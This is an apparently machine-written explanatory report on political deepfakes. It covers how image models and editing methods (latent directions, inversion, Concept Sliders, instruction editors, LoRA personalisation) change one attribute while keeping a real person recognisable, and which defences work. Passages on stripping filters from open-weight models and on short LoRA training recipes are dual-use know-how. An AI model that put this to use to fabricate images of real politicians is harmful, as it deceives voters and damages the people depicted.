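# Political deepfakes and precise image editing: how controllable image models change the threat and the defences

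## Image generators, photo editing and political deepfakes

A generative image model is a computer program, trained on a very large collection of images, that produces or alters pictures. It can work from a written description, an existing photograph, numerical settings or a mixture of these. People use such models to retouch portraits, draft advertisements and build backgrounds for films. Some also use them to make political deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered images, videos or recordings that show a political figure in events that did not happen as shown.

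Photographers were altering prints in the nineteenth century, and photo-editing software later let anyone with a computer and enough patience do the same. The image models of 2025 and 2026 add precise control. A user can change one thing in a real photograph by typing a sentence, and the person in it stays recognisable. This section covers how much that control adds to the existing threat from faked photographs. It includes video and audio only where the evidence mixes them with still images, as collections of political fakes often do.

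### How a model makes a picture

The first models to produce convincing photographs of faces were generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to score real photographs higher and generated ones lower, and adjusting the generator so that its images score higher. After many rounds, the discriminator can barely distinguish the two. A single GAN produces only the kind of image it was trained on, so one trained on faces produces only faces. *Instruction-based Image Editing*, a survey by Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes GAN editors as mostly limited to narrow domains and coarse, large-scale changes.

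A diffusion model starts from noise. During training, software takes an image and blends random noise into it, a little at first and then more, according to the formula

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $z_0$ is the clean image in coded form, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\alpha_t$ is a number that falls from near 1 to near 0 as the step $t$ rises, so the blend changes from mostly image to mostly noise. The network learns to predict the noise from the blend, the step number and a text description. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step until an image remains. The text steers the result because it is an input to every prediction. Flow models are similar, but they learn the direction in which to move from noise towards an image. Zang and colleagues also describe autoregressive models,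 which build an image piece by piece and predict each piece from those before it, and newer unified models that combine this method with diffusion to follow instructions more closely.

Image generators use internal numerical codes to get from the user's input to the finished image. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, compresses each image into a much shorter code, adds and removes noise in that code, and expands the final code into a picture. The space of all such codes is called the model's latent space. In the simplest case, a GAN's latent space is the space of random numbers fed into its generator. Neighbouring points usually produce similar images, and one family of editing methods looks for a direction in the space that changes one feature, such as the age of a face, without changing anything else.

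### From face swaps to typed instructions

The word "deepfake" dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated intimate material made by face swapping, according to Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*. Free face-swapping programs followed within months. In 2019 the website ThisPersonDoesNotExist began to serve GAN portraits of fictitious people. *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns*, by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, DFRLab, traces how such portraits became profile pictures for fake accounts. Visitors to the site could not control the result, since each refresh of the page produced another random face. Text-driven diffusion models, popular from 2022, let users describe what they wanted, and DFRLab used one of them, Midjourney, to show a subject in front of the Statue of Liberty, the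 Eiffel Tower and the Pyramids. Keeping a real person recognisable when editing a photograph remained harder. Google's editor Nano Banana went viral in August 2025. Raisinghani (2026), in *Nano Banana 2*, dates its Pro version to that November and announces the next model in February 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026, and Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found in early testing that it preserved the likeness of people and pets much better than its predecessor. Nano Banana 2.1 followed two months later and is less likely to make edits the user did not ask for, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*.

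### One politician, three edits

In this invented example, a genuine photograph shows a politician, Helen Marsh, at a podium during a memorial for flood victims. She looks grave, and the sign behind her names a relief fund. An attribute is any describable feature of the image, such as her expression, age, skin tone or jacket, or the wording of the sign. Her identity is whatever makes the face hers rather than a similar woman's, so that a voter who knows her from television recognises her at once.

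For example, a photograph might show a grave-looking politician and a sign. Giving her a broad grin, or turning the sign into an advertisement for her own campaign, is a within-scene edit, which changes part of an existing photograph and keeps its scene. Putting her on the deck of a yacht with the same grave face is a new-scene edit, which places a person from a photograph in a newly generated scene. Zang and colleagues list the sign edit under "text modification" and the yacht edit under "background change", two of the standard tasks on which developers now test their editors.

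These pictures pose quite different problems for a journalist who has to check them. Marsh did attend the memorial, the room and the crowd are accurate, and other photographers' pictures of the day will match the fake in everything except her mouth. The yacht picture shows an event that never happened, so a reporter can ask which yacht it was, when the picture was taken, and whether anyone saw her board.

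An editor with disentangled control adds the grin and changes nothing else. Entanglement means that adding the grin also smooths the skin, narrows the jaw and makes the person look five years younger. Identity preservation is how far the edited person is still recognisable as the same person. Evaluators do not always separate identity preservation from disentanglement. *From Plans to Pixels* (2026) uses a five-point scale for identity preservation that covers both the subject's core identity and all the content the instruction left alone. An editor can do well on one and badly on the other, for example by keeping Marsh's face exactly but redrawing the mourners behind her.

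*Countering Malicious DeepFakes* (Juefei-Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses an older classification, which divides deepfakes into wholly synthetic faces, changes of attribute, swaps of identity and swaps of expression. Marsh's grin would not have counted as a change of attribute under this scheme, but there is little reason to separate the grin from the jacket when an editor takes typed instructions. The paper's point about risk still holds, however. It describes elections as a setting in which people can easily verify who the subject is but not what she said, so a fake can do harm without changing her identity.

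Most research has focused on a different kind of fake, the transfer of one person's identity onto another. Liu and colleagues collected 659 papers that define deepfakes explicitly or implicitly. Identity transfer appears in 95.3 per cent of them, and the alteration of someone who keeps their own identity in only 9.1 per cent. These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the papers, and the researchers reviewed by hand 120 papers where its reasoning and answer disagreed. The gap is large enough that a fair number of errors would not close it. The figures describe how researchers define deepfakes, not how many of each kind are in circulation.

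### Deepfakes, cheapfakes and jokes

A cheapfake is a misleading picture made by ordinary means such as cropping, splicing or a false caption. Paris and Donovan coined the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* and also applied it to lookalikes and slowed-down footage. The untouched photograph of Marsh becomes a cheapfake if somebody posts it with the words "Marsh opens new casino". Paris and Donovan argued that successful deception has never required advanced technology, and any claim about the danger of AI editing has to start from that baseline. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) add that cheapfakes and deepfakes are hard to separate in practice. The political fakes they gathered from social media often mix real and synthetic elements, or alter the background but not the people.

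European law defines deepfakes more broadly. Under the EU's AI Act the term covers AI-made or AI-manipulated content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful, so a fake picture of a burning parliament counts even with no politician in it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), content can be a deepfake even if nobody intended to deceive. Colour correction, cosmetic touches or the removal of a passer-by will usually not turn a photograph into a deepfake, but substantial AI editing of the background in a news picture may. On that reading, brightening the photograph of Marsh at the podium is ordinary retouching, while the grin at a memorial is very probably a deepfake, though it may alter fewer pixels. Many real edits will fall between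 these cases, and *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) describes the Act's line between legitimate processing and manipulation as blurry.

Whether a picture is a deepfake is a separate question from whether it deceives anyone. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials, political consultants and influencers. They sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal flattered or attacked the politician.

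| | Use of AI is obvious | Use of AI is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Flatters the politician** | "Soft fake": India's prime minister with religious iconography | "Auth fake": a speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's approval |
| **Attacks the politician** | "Deep roast": two opposition leaders face-swapped into a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deepfake" in a narrow sense: a speech altered to include controversial statements |

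Satire belongs on the left of the table, and it can persuade without fooling anybody. One Indian consultant told the researchers that his team had made an image of a candidate more cartoonish so that viewers would know it was artificial but still take the message. Campaign material can fall on either side. A candidate who consents to a dubbed speech has no grievance, but voters may not know that software dubbed it unless the campaign discloses this. Daepp and colleagues found that deception was neither the main motive for using AI nor its main effect. Their finding may understate deception, because people who make hidden attacks have good reason to avoid interviews.

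A picture can also change from satire to deception after publication. The European Commission allows lighter labelling for satire that is evident to its audience, and does not expect publishers to plan for reposts beyond the audience they could reasonably foresee. A joke picture of Marsh on her yacht, posted on a humour page, may reach other readers a week later as a cropped screenshot and deceive them without any further use of an image model.

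### Dual use, and who runs the model

Precise image editing is a "dual use" technology, meaning that the same capability serves harmless and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises the ability to update a single product, background or piece of text while preserving the subject and composition around it. An advertising agency needs that to put a new slogan on last month's poster, and a forger needs nothing more to rewrite the sign behind Marsh. Film studios want an actor to look the same from one generated setting to the next, which requires the same capability as the yacht edit. Liu and colleagues note that psychologists could change only the apparent ethnicity of a face and measure whether people judge it differently. Both that experiment and the most convincing kind of forgery require well-disentangled control, which changes one attribute without altering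 the others.

A developer therefore cannot remove the dangerous capability and keep the useful one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for the model, acknowledges that the model's added realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, including political ones. The safeguards have to pick out bad requests from among far more ordinary ones. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, so a filter that wrongly blocked one in a thousand would block about three million a week.

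Such filtering is possible because ChatGPT Images is a hosted service, meaning that OpenAI runs the model on its own servers and every request passes through them. OpenAI checks the text before generation starts, any photograph the user uploads, the text and photograph together, and the finished picture before the user sees it. It also attaches a provenance record, which is signed metadata about how the file was made and edited, and a watermark, which is a signal in the pixels that a matching detector can read.

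An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Stable Diffusion is the best-known example. Users can run such a model on their own machines, where no company sees their requests. The maker may include a filter and a watermark, but a user with modest skill can delete the code that applies them, and can also train the model further on photographs of a particular politician.

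Most defences depend on this difference. Refusals work only when a company stands between the user and the model, and watermarks and provenance records are reliable only where such a company applies them. Concept erasure, which alters a model's parameters so that it no longer produces a given person, remains in effect when the model is downloaded, though the new owner may be able to retrain the model to produce that person. Image cloaking and detection software do not require the model maker's help. People cloak a photograph before sharing it by adding a faint perturbation that makes AI editors fail on it. Both defences have to work against every model in circulation, including those released after the defence was designed. In fieldwork that ended in June 2024, more than a year before Nano Banana, Daepp and colleagues found that guardrails affected what ordinary volunteers produced but did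 not constrain more technical actors.

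## How a model changes one attribute and leaves the rest alone

Image models learn from photographs, where some attributes often appear together. For example, older people wear glasses more often than younger people do. A model trained on ordinary portraits links the two, so an edit meant only to make someone look older may also add glasses. In *Enjoy Your Editing*, Zhuang, Koyejo and Schwing (2021) report this fault in earlier editing methods that they ran on faces.

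Entanglement is a practical problem for forgers as well as retouchers. If adding a grin to the face of Helen Marsh, the invented politician at the flood memorial, also changes anything else, anyone with the original photograph can point to the difference, and people who know her face may sense that something is wrong.

Lopsided training data makes the fault worse. In *GANalyzer*, Fard, Mahoor and colleagues (2023) generated about 100,000 random faces with StyleGAN3, a GAN for portraits. Classifiers labelled more than 77 per cent of the faces happy and only about 3 per cent angry, and fewer than 1 per cent were angry women. If the training photographs were as lopsided as the output, the model had very few examples of angry women to learn from.

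### Directions in a GAN's latent space

Much of the early work on this problem used GANs. Newer editors work differently, but researchers keep returning to the same ideas.

In a basic GAN, the latent space is the input space, Z, whose random numbers follow a bell curve. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) explain why some entanglement in Z is unavoidable. Their example is a training set with no long-haired men. Every part of Z has to produce a plausible face, so training bends the space to close the gap left by the missing long-haired men. Moving in a straight line towards longer hair then also makes the face more feminine.

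StyleGAN, which Karras and colleagues built at the chip maker NVIDIA, uses a small network to turn each random code z, a list of 512 numbers, into an intermediate code w of the same length. The generator then makes the face from w. Unlike codes in the original space, Z, those in the intermediate space, W, do not have to follow a bell curve, so training can undo much of the bending in Z. Karras and colleagues expected this to happen because realistic faces are easier to generate from a straighter space, and their measurements showed that W was less entangled than Z.

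Making a face look older requires finding the direction that corresponds to "older". In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) generated 500,000 random faces and used a classifier to score each one for smile, age, gender, glasses and head pose. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 codes with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and fitted a flat boundary between the two groups, using 70 per cent of the codes and keeping the rest for testing. In Progressive GAN, which predates StyleGAN, every boundary correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the test codes and more than 75 per cent of the hundreds of thousands of less clear-cut faces, so smiling faces, for example, lie mostly on one side of a plane.

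The editing direction $n$ is an arrow of length 1 that crosses the boundary at right angles. To edit a face with code $w$, the software computes

$$w' = w + \alpha n$$

and generates a new picture from $w'$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. A positive value adds the attribute and a negative value removes it. The same formula works in Z.

Entanglement appears here as an angle. If the smile direction $n_1$ and the age direction $n_2$ are perpendicular, their dot product $n_1 \cdot n_2$ is zero, and a step along one has no effect on the score for the other. If they are not, the software can subtract from the smile direction the part that points along age:

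$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\,n_2$$

This subtraction is called projection. Real codes have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses three. Suppose the smile direction is $n_1 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and the age direction is $n_2 = (1, 0, 0)$, both of length 1. Their dot product is 0.8. With $\alpha = 3$, the plain edit adds $(2.4, 1.8, 0)$ to the code, which raises the smile score by 3 but also raises the age score by 2.4. The projected direction is $(0.8, 0.6, 0) - 0.8 \times (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0.6, 0)$. With the same $\alpha$, it adds $(0, 1.8, 0)$, and the age score doesn't change.

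After projection, the smile score rises by only 1.08 instead of 3. Raising it by the full 3 would take an $\alpha$ of about 8.3 and a step of length 5, compared with length 3 for the plain edit. The method fails when steps are long. Shen and colleagues found that faces pushed too far from the boundary no longer looked like the same person. They also calculated that in 512 dimensions fewer than one random code in a million lies more than 5 units from a given boundary. The more two attributes overlap, the further a clean edit has to move into codes that the generator has rarely or never used.

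The method still worked well in many cases. Ageing a woman's face with Progressive GAN tended to make her look male, and subtracting the gender direction largely stopped this. In StyleGAN's Z space, Shen and colleagues used projection to age a face without adding glasses. Projection achieved almost nothing in W, because the directions there were already nearly perpendicular. Ageing a face in W still added glasses, so perpendicular directions in the code do not guarantee independent attributes in the picture. The researchers suspect that a flat boundary fits W poorly.

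They also used face recognition software to compare each face before and after editing, scoring the loss of likeness from 0 to 1. In W, adding a smile scored 0.21, ageing 0.28, adding glasses 0.37, changing gender 0.40 and turning the head 0.46. Similarly, *A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks* (Nickabadi, Saeedi Fard and colleagues, 2022) classifies age as part of a person's identity, but not a smile. This helps someone faking a picture of a politician, because a change of expression can completely alter the meaning of a scene, yet it loses the least likeness of these edits.

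In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) looked for controls one step further into the generator. StyleGAN2 converts w into 9,088 style values, each of which adjusts one channel inside the network. They scored each space on how close each of its numbers comes to controlling a single attribute, with 1 as the maximum. Z scored 0.31, W scored 0.54 and the style values scored 0.75. Some of the controls were very narrow, with separate values for whether an ear is visible, its shape and whether it has an earring. Finding a control typically took 10 to 30 example pictures, whereas InterFaceGAN needs about 20,000.

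However, Wu and colleagues found a control of this kind for only 16 of the 26 attributes they tried. The other ten included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". Youth involves several features, including skin, hair and face shape, so it is not surprising that no single number controls it. The goal of leaving "the rest" alone is also vague, because someone must first decide what belongs to the attribute. No formula determines whether grey hair is part of making Marsh older or an unwanted side effect.

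### Getting a real photograph into the model

The methods described so far edit faces that the model invented. To edit a photograph of a real person, the software first has to find a code from which the generator reproduces that photograph, a step called inversion. One approach starts from a rough guess and adjusts the code until the output matches, which took about three minutes per picture in tests by Shen and colleagues. Another trains a second network, an encoder, to produce the code directly. The encoder took less than a tenth of a second per picture but lost more of the person's likeness.

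Not every real face has an exact match in W. StyleGAN normally feeds the same code to all 18 of its layers, but researchers found a closer match by feeding each layer a different code. The software can then adjust 9,216 numbers instead of 512, and the match becomes much closer. However, these combinations of codes lie outside the region the generator trained on, and editing directions work badly there.

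Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, call this the trade-off between distortion, the difference between the photograph and its reconstruction, and editability. To demonstrate it, they generated a picture of a car from W, inverted it into the larger space to get a near-identical copy, and applied the same edits to both. The edits changed the original cleanly but warped the copy. An edit's effect depends on the code, so two pictures that look almost the same can respond quite differently. Their own encoder stays close to W, accepting a slightly worse match in return for better edits.

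In *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021) avoided much of the trade-off by changing the generator. Their method finds an editable code that produces roughly the right face, then retrains the generator slightly until that code reproduces the photograph. A penalty during training limits changes to the rest of the latent space. Their reconstructions scored 0.90 on a face-recognition measure where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for three earlier methods. In one demonstration, they tuned a single generator to a group of political and business leaders, whose faces stayed recognisable through several edits.

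By 2021, researchers could change a well-known politician's expression or age in a photograph and keep the likeness. This took technical skill and some retraining for each new face. A generator trained on portraits also could not rewrite the sign behind Marsh or put her on a yacht.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

InterFaceGAN needs a classifier to identify which faces are smiling. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that it is impossible in general for a model to separate attributes such as smile and age using only unlabelled pictures.

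The theorem concerns data produced by two or more independent factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$. It states that infinitely many reversible transformations $f$ scramble these factors without changing their overall distribution. In the scrambled version every new coordinate depends on every old factor, or in symbols

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

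A model built on the scrambled factors produces the same pictures, with the same frequencies, as one built on the original factors. Unlabelled pictures therefore cannot show which set of factors is right.

Suppose smile and age are independent and follow the same bell curve. Then $a = (\text{smile} + \text{age})/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (\text{smile} - \text{age})/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent and follow that same curve. A model that learned $a$ and $b$ would fit the photographs as well as one that learned smile and age, but turning up $a$ would make a face both happier and older.

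This result applies to arbitrary data. Real images have structure, and a model whose design happens to suit that structure may still separate the factors. Locatello and colleagues say that the task need not be impossible in practice, but that success has to come from assumptions built into the model and the data. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven simple datasets, mostly of drawn shapes and small objects. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

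Supervised editing is still possible under the theorem, because classifier scores, captions and before-and-after pairs all contain information that unlabelled pictures lack. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) treats both explicit and implicit supervision as ways around it. But supervised edits may change more than the intended attribute. If nearly every face labelled "old" also wears glasses, a boundary fitted to those labels will pick up the glasses too. To prevent this, the labelled examples have to include enough young people with glasses and old people without them.

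### Editing with words

Diffusion and flow models build a picture over many steps, each guided by the text, so they lack the short code that made GAN editing simple. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) note in *Concept Sliders* that changing a word in the description and running the model again often changes the structure of the whole image. A user who changes "a woman at a podium" to "an old woman at a podium" may get a different woman at a different podium.

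Prompt-to-Prompt, a method from 2022, reduces the problem by working on the model's cross-attention, the part of the network that links each word of the description to regions of the picture. The method makes the new picture from the altered description but reuses links from the original run, so the podium stays where it was. But according to Gandikota and colleagues, each new edit needs its own run, and a carelessly worded edit can change a person's race along with their age.

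Their own method returns to the idea of a direction, but places it in the model's parameters. A Concept Slider is a small add-on to a diffusion model whose own parameters stay fixed. For a layer with parameters $W_0$, the modified layer is

$$W = W_0 + \alpha BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices with far fewer numbers than $W_0$. Researchers call such an add-on a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. As in the GAN formula, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and the user can change it without any retraining.

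To train an age slider, the developer picks a target such as "person", a positive description $c_+$ such as "old person" and a negative one $c_-$ such as "young person". The developer also lists attributes $p$ that the slider should leave alone, such as the names of races. Training then pushes the slider's noise prediction for the target description $c$ towards a goal built from the original model's predictions. If $N(d)$ stands for the noise that the original model predicts when given the description $d$, the goal is

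$$N(c) + \eta \sum_{p} \big[ N(c_+ \text{ and } p) - N(c_- \text{ and } p) \big]$$

Every term uses the same noisy image and step, and $\eta$ is a weight. According to *FreeSliders* (2025), which uses the method as a baseline, training reduces the mean squared difference between the slider's prediction and a combination of the original model's predictions.

The subtraction inside the brackets isolates the target attribute. Each protected attribute appears in both terms, so subtracting a young person of a given race from an old person of the same race leaves age, while race mostly cancels. InterFaceGAN finds a direction and then projects out the unwanted part, whereas this objective is designed to keep that part out from the start. It protects only the attributes the developer lists, so an age slider trained with a list of races may still add glasses.

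Gandikota and colleagues compared their sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt on two scores. The first measures how much closer the picture moved to a description of the edit (higher is better), and the second measures how different the edited picture looks from the original (lower is better). For age, the slider scored 3.93 and 0.06, against 1.10 and 0.15 for Prompt-to-Prompt. For making objects rusty, the two methods moved the picture about equally far towards the description, at 7.60 and 7.67, but the slider changed the image much less, at 0.09 against 0.25. It also changed the picture less in the other two tabulated tests, hair and sky. All four tests are the developers' own, and they cover only a few attributes. The team also copied some of StyleGAN's controls into a diffusion model as sliders, so directions found in one kind of model can be useful in another.

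InstructPix2Pix is a diffusion model further trained to take a picture and a typed instruction and return the edited picture. The user does not have to describe the whole scene or train a slider. Gandikota and colleagues say that it handles a wide range of edits but gives little control over their strength.

The same objection applies to its successors. Zarei, Nag and colleagues (2026) write in *SliderEdit++* that FLUX.1 Kontext, Qwen-Image-Edit, Nano Banana and GPT-Image can follow complex instructions but return a single fixed result. If a user asks for Marsh to look a little less grave, the model determines how much his expression changes. A user who dislikes the result has to reword the request and try again, with no guarantee of getting the right amount.

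### Adding a strength control

Several groups have tried to restore the control over the strength of an edit that GAN editing had. *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025) extends an instruction editor to accept a number along with the written instruction, which sets the strength from no change to the full edit. It used existing image models to produce training examples, each consisting of a picture, an instruction, a strength and a result, and then filtered out the poor ones. *SliderEdit* (2025) gives each part of a longer instruction its own slider, so a user who asks for a smile and a darker jacket can adjust them separately. *FlowSlider* (2026) needs no extra training. It also tested the most direct approach, multiplying the model's own edit by a number, and describes it as typically unstable.

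When Zarei and colleagues tested existing sliders, small movements sometimes caused sudden jumps in the image, for example in hair colour, and moving one slider could disturb what another controlled. They attribute the jumps in SliderEdit to its training. SliderEdit trains a small add-on that, at full strength, cancels the edit instruction, and it produces intermediate results by turning the add-on partly down. Training covers only the two ends of the slider, so nothing ensures that the image changes gradually between them.

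During training, SliderEdit++ also picks two random slider positions and the point halfway between them, and penalises the model if its prediction at the halfway point differs from the average of its predictions at the other two. Equal steps on the slider should then produce roughly equal steps in the prediction. Small changes in the prediction can still cause a visible jump in the picture, so SliderEdit++ applies the same penalty to the decoded pictures, using a separate vision network to compare them.

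For several sliders at once, they measure how the model's prediction changes when each slider alone cancels its part of the instruction. Writing these changes as $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$, they train the model so that

$$\delta_a \perp \delta_b$$

which means that the two changes are perpendicular. This is the condition from InterFaceGAN again, now applied to a modern editor's predictions. Perpendicular directions did not stop StyleGAN from adding glasses in W, so the condition is no guarantee here either, and the finished pictures still need testing.

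Zarei and colleagues built a benchmark for this called SlideBench. It has five examples of each of 57 kinds of edit, from lighting and crowd density to ageing and fine changes to a face. SliderEdit++ beat the strongest earlier method by 18.5 per cent on the benchmark's overall score and ran 3 to 20 times faster than existing sliders. The speed matters because people use a slider by moving it back and forth and watching the result.

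### Measuring unwanted change

Side effects are hard to measure. In 2021 Zhuang and colleagues wrote that no good numerical measure of image editing existed, and suggested two partial ones. The first uses face recognition software to check that the edited person still matches the original. The second uses classifiers to check whether other attributes have changed.

Wu and colleagues had turned the classifier check into a measure called Attribute Dependency. For an edit aimed at attribute $t$, it is the average of

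$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq t} \frac{\Delta l_i}{\sigma(l_i)}$$

over many pictures. Here $\Delta l_i$ is the change in the classifier score for another attribute $i$, $\sigma(l_i)$ is the normal spread of that score, and $k$ is the number of other attributes. If a grin shifts the age score by 0.5 of its normal spread and the glasses score by 0.1, and leaves hair colour alone, the result is 0.2. The researchers also report the largest single shift, which would be 0.5 in this case. For a forged picture the largest shift is probably the more useful figure, since one obvious side effect is enough to raise suspicion.

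An editor that does nothing would get a perfect score on any measure of preservation, so Wu and colleagues compare methods only where each has changed the target attribute by the same amount. For a similar reason, SlideBench gives less weight to smooth sliders that barely alter the picture. It also tests whether sliders are independent by moving one while holding the others still and measuring how much the picture's match to descriptions of the other attributes varies.

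Each measure also has limits. Face recognition and face classifiers do not cover the mourners behind Marsh. A distance between whole pictures covers them, but it counts the requested grin along with every other change. Classifiers can detect only the attributes they were trained to detect.

Recent results show how much the choice of measure matters. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (Garibi, Kamenetsky and colleagues, 2026) compares FLUX.1 Kontext, which follows typed instructions, with its own method, which uses explicit directions inside an encoder. The encoder turns a photograph of a face into codes for an image generator, as the next section explains. Each system had to make edits that need fine control and show the altered person in a range of new scenes. Higher numbers are better.

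| Method | Same face across the new pictures | Requested edit present | Scene matches the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kontext, edit and new scene in one instruction | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Kontext, edit first and new scene second | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Explicit directions, Omni-ID encoder | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Explicit directions, PuLID encoder | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

On these automatic scores, Kontext applies the edit as reliably as the explicit directions when given one instruction, and keeps the face as consistent when given two, but neither version does both. The gap was larger in 250 pairwise human judgements, where participants preferred the explicit directions in 85 per cent of comparisons with the one-instruction version and 83 per cent of those with the two-step version. Garibi and colleagues say that Kontext introduced many visible flaws that the automatic scores did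 not capture.

The first column compares the generated pictures with one another and not with the source photograph, so a method could score well by drawing the same wrong face each time. Kontext was also working outside its main purpose, which is to edit one picture. The comparison leaves out newer hosted editors such as ChatGPT Images 2.5 and Nano Banana 2.1, which may do better.

### Are explicit directions gone or only hidden?

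Instruction editors have made explicit directions unnecessary for most edits. Typing "make her smile" is easier than fitting a boundary to thousands of faces, and instructions work on whole scenes, whereas the GAN methods were mostly confined to portraits.

There is good evidence that current systems still contain such directions. Garibi and colleagues found usable directions in an existing encoder without retraining it. They used the same kind of linear classifier that InterFaceGAN had used six years earlier, and also found directions by subtracting the average code of faces without an attribute from the average code of faces with it. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) describes a small add-on that gives an instruction editor a single direction for room lighting. Applying it with a positive or negative sign switches the scene between lights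 on and lights off.

The first finding shows that directions were already present in a face encoder, so "hidden" is a fair description there. The second shows that developers can train a direction into an instruction editor, which is weaker evidence about what the editor does when given an ordinary sentence. It is still unclear whether the editor then follows something like a hidden direction or computes each edit afresh from the picture and the words.

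Explicit control still has a clear advantage over text where words are imprecise. Garibi and colleagues cite eye openness and nose shape as features that are hard to adjust by text. A slider also lets the user make changes too slight to describe easily in a sentence, such as eyes a fraction more closed or a mouth a few per cent less stern. That is useful in retouching, and it would be equally useful to someone who wanted to make a politician look slightly tired or cold in an otherwise genuine picture.

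## How a model keeps a real person recognisable

An edit that makes Helen Marsh look tired in a genuine photograph leaves most of her face as the camera recorded it. Putting her on the deck of a yacht is harder, because she may have to turn her head, squint into the sun or laugh, and the picture from the flood memorial shows none of that. The model has to draw a new face that people who know her still accept as hers. Engineers call this personalisation, and since 2022 the number of photographs it needs has fallen from hundreds to one.

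### Faces the model already knows

Image models train on billions of captioned pictures, and some people appear in them so often that a model can produce their face from their name alone. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures this takes. They had early versions of Stable Diffusion draw 400 politicians and 400 celebrities, 1,000 times each, and used face recognition software to compare the results with the training photographs. They then sorted the people by number of training photographs and looked for the point where the likeness jumped. That point lay between 200 and 600 images for faces and for art styles, which they tested in the same way.

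The estimate assumes that people with many photographs and people with few are otherwise alike. A direct test would require training new models on different numbers of pictures of the same person, which Verma and colleagues estimate would cost about $10 million per person. The models they used are also old, and newer ones may need more or fewer pictures.

In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave four newer open-weight models the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia entries, from film stars to obscure figures. The models tended to produce closer likenesses of more famous people, though the correlations were only moderate (0.36 to 0.53). When a model has not learned to link a name to a face, it generates a plausible face based on the sex and ethnicity the name suggests. A request for "Helen Marsh" would probably produce a convincing image of a stranger.

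Alper and colleagues also found a way to check, without a photograph, whether a model has learned a particular person's face. If it has, the faces it generates from repeated requests for that person tend to vary less. They also tested whether the average of these faces closely resembles the faces the model generates for other names. For the more famous half of the list, the two tests combined distinguished real names from slightly altered ones such as "Jolie Fuster" about 90 per cent of the time on one model, and 78 to 83 per cent on the others. For the least famous tenth, they did little better than chance. Everyone in that tenth has a Wikipedia entry, which many candidates for local office do not.

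### Training on a few photographs

Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a new face. In 2022 Google researchers published DreamBooth, which retrains an image model on a handful of photographs of one subject and ties that subject to a rare word, which the user can then put into any description. Textual inversion, from the same year, leaves the model unchanged and searches for a numerical code that acts as a new word for the person.

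Most hobbyists settled on LoRA, the kind of add-on that Concept Sliders use. To capture a likeness, they train it on noisy photographs of one person, which reduces the average of

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's guess at the noise $\epsilon$ in the blend $z_t$, and $c$ is a caption containing the person's name or code word. To guess well, the add-on has to store what the person looks like.

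*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) collected the recipes that makers of such add-ons publish. Some popular add-ons used about 200 photographs, but many used as few as 20. One tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a well-equipped gaming computer has. The finished add-on can depict only one person, but anyone who downloads it can make any number of pictures of that person without repeating the training.

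### Turning a face into a code

A developer trains a face encoder once, on many people, to turn a photograph of any face into a code that an image generator can use. The encoder then works for new people without further training.

Garibi and colleagues describe the design that their method builds on. An image network first converts the photograph into a grid of features. A second network, called a Q-Former, has a fixed set of learned queries. Each query gathers information from the grid and produces a token, which is a short list of numbers. The image generator uses these identity tokens, along with the text, as it removes the noise. The queries tend to specialise. In one encoder, separate queries drew mainly on the eyes, the nose and the lips, and each focused on the same part of the face from one person to the next.

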